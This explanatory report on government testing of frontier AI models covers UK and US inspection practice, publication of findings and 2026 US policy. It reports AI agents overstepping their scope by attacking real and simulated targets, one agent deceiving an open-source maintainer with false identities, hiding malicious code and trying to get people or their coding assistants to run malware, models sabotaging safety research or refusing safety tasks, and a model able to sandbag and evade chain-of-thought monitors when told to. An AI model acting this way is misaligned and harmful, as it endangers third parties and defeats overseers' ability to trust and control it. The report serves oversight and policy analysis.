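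Vague instructions explain at most part of this behaviour. UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human employee might also misread such a reply, but probably not as permission to attack strangers.

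The 29.2% figure reflects both willingness and skill, because it counts only completed attacks. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. But the institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds more often than the older models, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its system card of 3 September, which describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The table compares the institute's main result with three of OpenAI's, all obtained without the usual protections around the models. The figures for the first two OpenAI tests are for the models at maximum reasoning effort.

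| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: followed improper instructions from other agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Both sets of results can be right, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI built the planted-target test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It says it did not train Astra on that test, but training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two pieces of infrastructure and is limited evidence about other situations. The difference between the results is a good argument for outside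 testing, because anyone who had read only the company's results would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in the institute's simulation too.

UK AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it find this behaviour. That approach works for kinds of failure that have happened before, but the institute calls detecting entirely new kinds an "urgent and open technical question".

### The live-internet incident of July 2026

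One of those earlier incidents happened in the institute's own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. They had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the real internet, partly so the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

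Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The institute found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models. These figures don't give a reliable rate of misconduct for Mythos 5, because its runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The rate is also unreliable because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

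That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

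The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents hadn't broken out of the institute's sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute ran the agents with no network restrictions, but not that agents without classifiers then attacked real targets. His criticism of the set-up is fair, and the institute largely accepts it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. But the open connection explains only how the agent could reach real people,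 not why it deceived them without being told to.

UK AISI also cites a faulty prompt that, in some runs, made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. Very hard tasks may push models towards breaking rules. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct information. UK AISI adds that staff had not told the agents to avoid contact with real people, because they hadn't thought it necessary.

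The monitoring was also too slow. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity took place from 25 to 28 July, and the institute noticed it only when its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

The incident exposed a risk in inspection. Inspectors can see the most a model can do when it has tools, a hard goal and no safeguards, but these conditions also make a serious accident more likely. Private testing has the same problem. In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude was told in an outside partner's test environment that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

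Afterwards the institute began to restrict agents' access to parts of the internet and to introduce live monitoring that can block the agents, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. The institute is adding checks that a task can be solved in the intended way, and planned an independent review by METR.

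By December the institute had moved its hardest cyber test offline. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all attempts ran without internet access on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. Inspectors could therefore find a dangerous ability in at least these models without connecting them to the internet.

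According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), another set-up error, a misconfigured router inside the simulation, let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the test easier than the institute had intended but didn't expose anyone outside the simulation.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a conduct test in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may do something harmful because its reasoning treats the targets as fictional. The institute doesn't know how far this second possibility explains Mythos 5's conduct in July. Its analysis of whether the agent treated its targets as real gave "a mixed picture".

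Researchers often measure test awareness by searching a model's answers and chain of thought for remarks that the situation looks like a test. They can also ask the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. Souly and colleagues gave four models simulated research jobs and found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-related research tasks. The preview was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to say unprompted that it might be in a test. It may have noticed less, or only written less about what it noticed.

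In April 2026, UK AISI described newer tests of this kind, some of which examined whether a model would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and the other models in 0% to 4%, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a secondary account. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, the model's written reasoning didn't match what it then did. Evaluation awareness may have lowered all of these rates. The testers also measured whether a model could recognise that it hadn't written the earlier part of its transcript, since noticing this could reveal the test to the model.

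Agents can also search their surroundings for clues. In another experiment that month, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. UK AISI reported that, despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers respond partly by making their simulations more realistic and removing such clues. In some conduct tests, a second AI model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model remarks that it may be in a test, the second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. This produces more conversations without such remarks, but the tested model may still be treating the situation as a test.

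Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on a test on purpose, and to evade their monitors, it could do so undetected. The result doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own. But if inspectors find no sign of sandbagging in a model's reasoning, they can't conclude that its low score reflects its real ability. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and also tests the monitors that AI companies use internally.

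Another response is to replace invented situations with records of real work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to see how Astra would have handled them. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct. Real tasks should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, although it may still notice that its tools are simulated. Government inspectors would need the developer's cooperation to copy this method, because the developer holds the records.

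## What happens to the findings before and after release

Inspectors usually tell the developer about a finding first, while there may still be time to act on it. The public learns of it only if the company mentions it in the system card or if the inspectors' political superiors let them publish it.

### From the tester to the public

Suppose that five days before a launch, inspectors find a jailbreak that gets a model to explain a difficult step in making a toxin. They send the prompts and the model's answers to the developer's safety team, which tries to reproduce the result. If the team succeeds, it may have time to retrain a filter, because the filter is separate from the main model. Retraining the main model would take longer and might delay the launch. The team might also conclude that textbooks already explain the step, and do nothing. The inspectors can dispute the team's response,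 but the company's executives decide what to do.

The company then writes the system card, in which it can quote the inspectors, paraphrase them or leave them out. OpenAI's card for o1 mentioned the joint American and British tests of 2024 without giving their results. The later cards that Transformer examined did not mention the US centre. This could be because the centre found nothing new, because its findings were secret, or because the companies chose not to include them.

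Inspectors can also publish their own report if their superiors agree. British ministers could in principle withhold a report, as the US Commerce Department's leaders did for months with the results on DeepSeek-R1.

Outsiders don't know how much a developer can edit these reports, because no published agreement covers the question. A developer might reasonably ask to check a draft for trade secrets, but letting it remove an unflattering conclusion would be a much greater concession.

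Other findings are classified. Under the executive order of June 2026, the Treasury and two security agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Under this process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). A company might therefore never learn of problems the government found in its model, and so could not fix them.

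| Document | Who writes it | Who can shorten or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the developer | Inspectors | Inspectors and their superiors |
| System card | Developer | Developer |
| British public report | UK AISI | Ministers, in principle; the developer's rights are unpublished |
| American public report | US centre | Commerce Department and White House; the developer's rights are unpublished |
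| Classified cyber assessment | US security agencies | Director of the NSA decides on sharing with developers and researchers |

### Cases in which a finding changed something

The best-documented effects of these findings are on safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the US centre had reported, and Anthropic restructured its filters after government testers broke them. The companies could make these changes without giving up a product.

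It is harder to show that a finding has changed a release date. Transformer reports that the Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, with the US centre peripherally involved. Five Democratic senators wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had also limited public access to the model after discussions with the administration, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Neither account attributes the delay or the limits to a test result. UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, which may have contributed, but the published accounts describe a negotiation between a company and politicians.

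The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 more severely, but it used its legal powers to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president.

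| Case | What changed | Role of a government finding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | Direct cause, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Anthropic restructured them | Direct cause, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Later release and limited access | Unclear |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Apparently small; the government used export controls |

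There is no documented case of a voluntary inspection stopping a release by itself. This may have happened privately, since a company that abandoned a model after bad results would have little reason to announce it. Inspectors may also have influenced smaller decisions, such as which customers got a model first, without anyone recording it. But the public evidence supports only the claim that voluntary inspections have led to better safeguards.

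The senators seem to have been unsure who makes these decisions. They addressed their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, but not to the head of the testing centre.

### What the two governments publish

UK AISI has published hacking and conduct results on named American models, and a detailed account of its failure to contain agents in July 2026. It has withheld more of its biology results, including those from the joint tests of 2024. This looks sensible, because a hacking score gives an attacker little help, while a detailed account of which biological questions a model answers well could save an attacker time.

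The American centre took part in the two joint reports of 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. After that, its known evaluation reports were about Chinese models that anyone could download. They covered three DeepSeek models in 2025, then Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on the last evaluation before the halt, which rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed. These reports included American models for comparison.

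The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If each of those five reports covers one evaluation, the centre had published about one in eight. The true share could be higher or lower, because the centre may count evaluations differently or have published other reports.

The centre also published research on methods. NIST lists posts on the science of AI measurement and on practices agreed with other countries' institutes. Americans could learn a good deal about how the centre measures models, but to find a government's results on a new American model, they usually had to read the British institute's reports.

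The government may have chosen Chinese models because it could publish results on a downloaded model without breaching a company's confidence. The reports also served the administration's interests by showing American models ahead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the choice while the other evaluations remain unpublished.

No law requires either body to publish its findings. The British institute has been more open so far, but that depends on ministers, who could change their minds as officials in Washington did in 2026.

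### The halt in American reports

In May 2026, within a week of announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed its page about them. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the page's address led to an error message on 11 May and later to the centre's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

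The Wall Street Journal reported the wider halt around 9 June, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. According to the same article, the announcement was missing because White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they were completing the order. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

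The administration did not publicly confirm this reason. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not mention the centre's reports. Five months later, the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press.

The reported reason would justify a short pause. The order creates a classified way of measuring hacking ability, and officials might not have wanted the centre to publish results they would soon classify. But this concern applies mainly to hacking, and less to reports on biology or software engineering. It should also have faded by early August, when MeriTalk, citing Axios, wrote that the White House had met its deadline for setting up the order's voluntary framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret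 AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them.

A second explanation is that officials were competing for control over model evaluation. The newspaper's sources said some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over it. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. In the same week as the order, the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre. These officials may have wanted both to protect secrets and to gain influence, and the anonymous accounts don't show which mattered more.

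The halt was never complete. In July CAISI published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the centre must have added to it later. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and UK AISI and CAISI updated it on 12 August. The centre's page, under the new name CAISSI, still listed the GLM-5.2 report in its news, according to NIST. In November NIST also published draft guidance on measuring uplift, which covered methods rather than a particular model.

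The Associated Press's statement on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. The two July reports were both about Chinese models. Officials have not explained them, but they seem to have made an exception or temporarily lifted the restriction. The halt changed less for American models than the news coverage suggests, because the centre's last known report devoted to one was the joint report on o1 in December 2024, a year and a half before the halt.

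Members of Congress from both parties objected. The Associated Press dates their questions to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already written to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific justification for blocking the centre's reports, and he wanted an answer by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). The letter also quoted the Kimi K3 assessment, so he evidently knew that some reports were still coming out.

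Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the centre to evaluate whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The July reports support his complaint. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards but has no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. The need to protect American companies' secrets can't explain this gap, because the missing results would have concerned Chinese products. The centre may have been short of staff or time.

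Letters from the minority party may go unanswered. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. It had not produced "a single responsive document", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her announcement doesn't mention the testing centre, so it is not evidence that Khanna got no reply.

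### Secrecy or publication

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak is useful to criminals until the developer blocks it, and a transcript that explains how to make a toxin stays useful even after that. Delaying publication can solve the first problem, and OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws publicly only after it had fixed them. Delay doesn't make it safe to publish the toxin transcript, or a weakness in a model that people have already downloaded.

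Companies also have secrets to protect, and they may be franker with inspectors who won't publish what they learn. The second argument is stronger when inspection is voluntary, because a company that fears embarrassment can offer less access next time. There is little evidence on whether companies do this. For the GLM-5.2 report, the centre tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters switched off and published their scores by name. Companies will evidently tolerate some publication, though this was an easy case because their models beat the Chinese one on most tests.

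Budd argues that publishing the centre's findings lets other researchers build on its work and helps businesses avoid models with known security problems. The Associated Press reports that critics worry the findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry, now that the centre's staff report informally to the White House. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether that is happening.

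Scientists also need enough detail to find mistakes. The centre reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In their joint assessment, the centre and UK AISI reported 24% for the same model on the same test. The difference may come from the settings or running the test again, and it doesn't change the conclusion that the best American models are well ahead. But other researchers can ask about the difference only because both numbers are public.

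Taylor (2026), who helped to establish the centre in 2023 and now runs an AI company, proposes a compromise in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The centre would publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Before buying a system, federal agencies could then require the seller to provide evidence from these tests.

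One objection to publishing tests is that they show adversaries what to evade. Taylor answers that the encryption algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison works well for test methods but badly for test questions. An encryption algorithm can be public because its users keep a separate key secret, but a test has no such key, so its questions have to stay secret.

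A summary avoids this problem if it publishes the method and scores but withholds the questions, as the GLM-5.2 report does. The centre describes each test, identifies the private ones and explains how it ran the models. For its test of whether models refuse malicious hacking requests, it gives the number of requests (30) and the kinds of activity they covered, but not their wording. A criminal would learn almost nothing from this, and a company's trade secrets would be safe because a score reveals little about how the company built its model.

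Readers can check some of the conclusions in such a summary. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (±4.5 points) and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% (±4.0 points). If these margins are standard errors, as in the centre's charts, the standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 6 points. The 19-point gap is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

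But nobody outside the centre can check whether PortBench is a fair test, because its tasks are private. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, the gap was only 12 points. GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public problems in training, or PortBench may happen to suit the American models. A few independent researchers could investigate this if the centre let them examine the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

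Summaries can also omit too much. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. That is enough for a government comparing two countries, but a hospital choosing between two American products would need the names. Readers also can't tell from a careful summary of one evaluation whether the inspectors completed others with worse results.

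A fixed publication rule would do more to prevent the suppression of inconvenient results than extra detail in occasional reports, because officials would have to break a public rule to suppress one. For every model it tests, the centre could publish a page within, say, 60 days of the model's release, giving the version, the days of access, the subjects tested and the main results. It could put anything hazardous in a classified annex for Congress, much as the five senators suggested for the administration's reply to their letter. Some developers might refuse to be tested on those terms, and while inspection remains voluntary, the government would have to accept their refusal or agree to keep the results secret.

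## The United States voluntary framework of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which led to the halt in the US centre's reports, also gave the American government a second way to see models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3 directed several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access. This framework is separate from the US centre's agreements with developers. It deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that was weak at hacking but dangerously good at virology.

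### Section 3, step by step

The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security lead the work. The secretary of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, and the secretary of Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Federal Register text gives NIST's director a consulting role and doesn't mention the testing centre.

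The agencies first had to develop the classified benchmark and a threshold of hacking ability above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Secrecy keeps the tasks out of models' training data and stops developers from aiming for a score just below the threshold. But it also means a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins tells companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask the government. Another law firm, Cooley, contrasts this secrecy with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying systems by risk in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

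The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order's wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the threshold or decides which models have passed it. Cooley takes it to mean that the director designates models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about real attacks than NIST does, but it may also want to use the model abilities it is measuring.

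The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The text gives the decision to share to all the agencies that run the benchmark, although Senator Budd's office described it as the NSA director's.

Suppose a company is training a model that has begun to find serious flaws in widely used software. Under the framework, the company can ask the government whether the model is covered. It does not have to ask, and section 3 imposes no duty on it if the answer is yes. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government can choose those partners together.

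The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get covered models for their own defence. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, so that a water utility, for example, could find and repair a flaw in the software that controls its pumps before criminals can search for it with the same model. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet from the same day, presents the framework mainly as a way to get trusted partners early access.

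The framework is therefore only partly an inspection scheme. Section 3 doesn't specify what officials should do with a model during those 30 days, whether they get a version without safeguards, or what happens if they find something alarming. It does require protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider leaks, though the order leaves the actual terms to the framework. The British memoranda contain little on these subjects.

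Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause limits only section 3, and a later section preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used existing export law to restrict two Anthropic models.

### What the 30 days mean

The order sets out an optional procedure that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one. Many accounts misreport this period. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, reports that the government gets access 30 days before a model's public release, which makes the order seem to impose a month's wait on every launch.

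If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January at the earliest, 61 days before the public release. Another developer might give the government three days of access and then release the model to its partners and the public on the same day. Both schedules would fit the order's wording, and neither developer would need the government's approval to release its model. The order gives no starting date for government access when a company has no trusted partners and releases its model directly to the public.

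An earlier draft seems to have gone much further, proposing a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal government authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled a planned signing on 21 May because he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders.

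The 90 days may not have been mandatory, because the article that says so may have simplified the draft. It describes the final order as asking for models "30 days before release", which leaves out the trusted partners. If the draft's 90 days ran until public release, they also aren't directly comparable with the final order's 30 days. In the example above, the government would still get the model two months before the public. But a compulsory 90-day review would have been a heavy burden for companies that now release models a month or two apart.

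### The secret framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start to use them. It also would not disclose who had seen the framework, as reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

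On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had not yet published the framework. It was still secret in October, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

The government has not published a list of participants. Five developers have agreements with the US centre, but those predate the framework and don't show that the companies have joined it. The only model publicly linked to the framework is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. CBS News reported that Sam Altman said the company had submitted it. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, 31 days after the White House announced that the framework was complete. That left just enough time for a full 30-day period, but OpenAI may have given the government access earlier or for only a few days. The public also doesn't know whether the NSA's director found that Astra was a covered frontier model.

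The White House withholds the names of the participants, the number of models they have submitted and the standard terms of access. The good reasons for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret don't apply to these details, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. Secrecy about the terms could also put off a small developer, whose lawyers would want to know how the government would protect the company's model before agreeing to share it.

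### The accord of 29 September

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, companies control and audit themselves, and the government doesn't examine any models. Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some later reports list xAI under SpaceX.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Suppose a model in training starts to break into its developer's computers. The company's internal controls should detect this, since the accord specifically covers models that gain access to systems in unintended ways, as well as cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the controls worked and that somebody fixed the problem. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. An independent committee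 of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is broader than the August framework in that it covers models during training, when several of the 2026 incidents happened, and isn't limited to hacking. But it doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards.

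Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, so this isn't a decisive objection. But financial auditors work to common accounting rules, and AI evaluators have no equivalent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The methods are also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Even an honest auditor could therefore approve controls that later fail.

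Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to enforce it by punishing companies that break public promises. This would probably work better for specific promises than for vague ones. The FTC could easily show that a company had never hired an auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

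Many of the same companies made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023 (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the people who wrote it knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough, and that the government would now need to act again. The incidents of summer 2026 support his view, since they happened at companies that already had internal controls.

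Sanger writes that the new accord goes beyond the old one by embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle. The other descriptions of the accord mention only an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators earlier that month, which may be the source of the claim.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

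| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company does nothing, though no law requires the companies to meet them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to check the controls against.

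### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials who set those dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

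Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs of the force: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Ferguson therefore helps oversee the accord and would also be involved in any FTC decision to enforce it.

The task force is a temporary advisory body. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for answering how the government should handle AI. That period would end on 12 February 2027. The task force's report is to cover, among other subjects, standards for advanced models, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the harm excessive regulation could do.

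It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, so it is broader than the June order. David Sacks leads the council, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes, and will oversee this main study of the risks. His calls reportedly helped to stop the stricter order in May.

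The task force could eventually recommend compulsory testing, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a White House account reported by Bloomberg. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The published accounts of the task force don't explain how its work relates to the August framework.

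### Whether developers must report incidents

The task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", Stan reports. They had not yet created a legal duty to report incidents when headlines in mid-October suggested that the White House had ordered the companies to report them.

The warning followed an incident at Anthropic. During testing between May and August 2026, the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch those organisations' systems and prevent a recurrence, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited the case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The charter reportedly also includes the question of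 whether the law should require companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards.

Emil Michael is responsible for building a reporting system that would give the government early warning of such events. Making it compulsory would require rules on what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it and what happens if the company doesn't. Jailbreaks show why defining an incident is difficult. Users try to get past the safeguards of popular chatbots all the time, so a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm the government with trivial cases. A duty limited to universal jailbreaks, or to attempts that produce dangerous help, would be more useful but would leave more to companies' judgement.

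None of the dates Reuters lists from the December meeting concerns incident reports. The October warning is best understood as political pressure, and a company that ignored it would risk displeasing officials who have other powers over it.

### What developers and critics want instead

OpenAI called the June order "an important step forward" and asked the government to build on it, saying that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this position to business interests as well as real concern, since a compulsory American review would favour large companies that can afford it and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the market. The suspicion is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether the rules would be good, because a company can profit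 from a rule that also makes the public safer.

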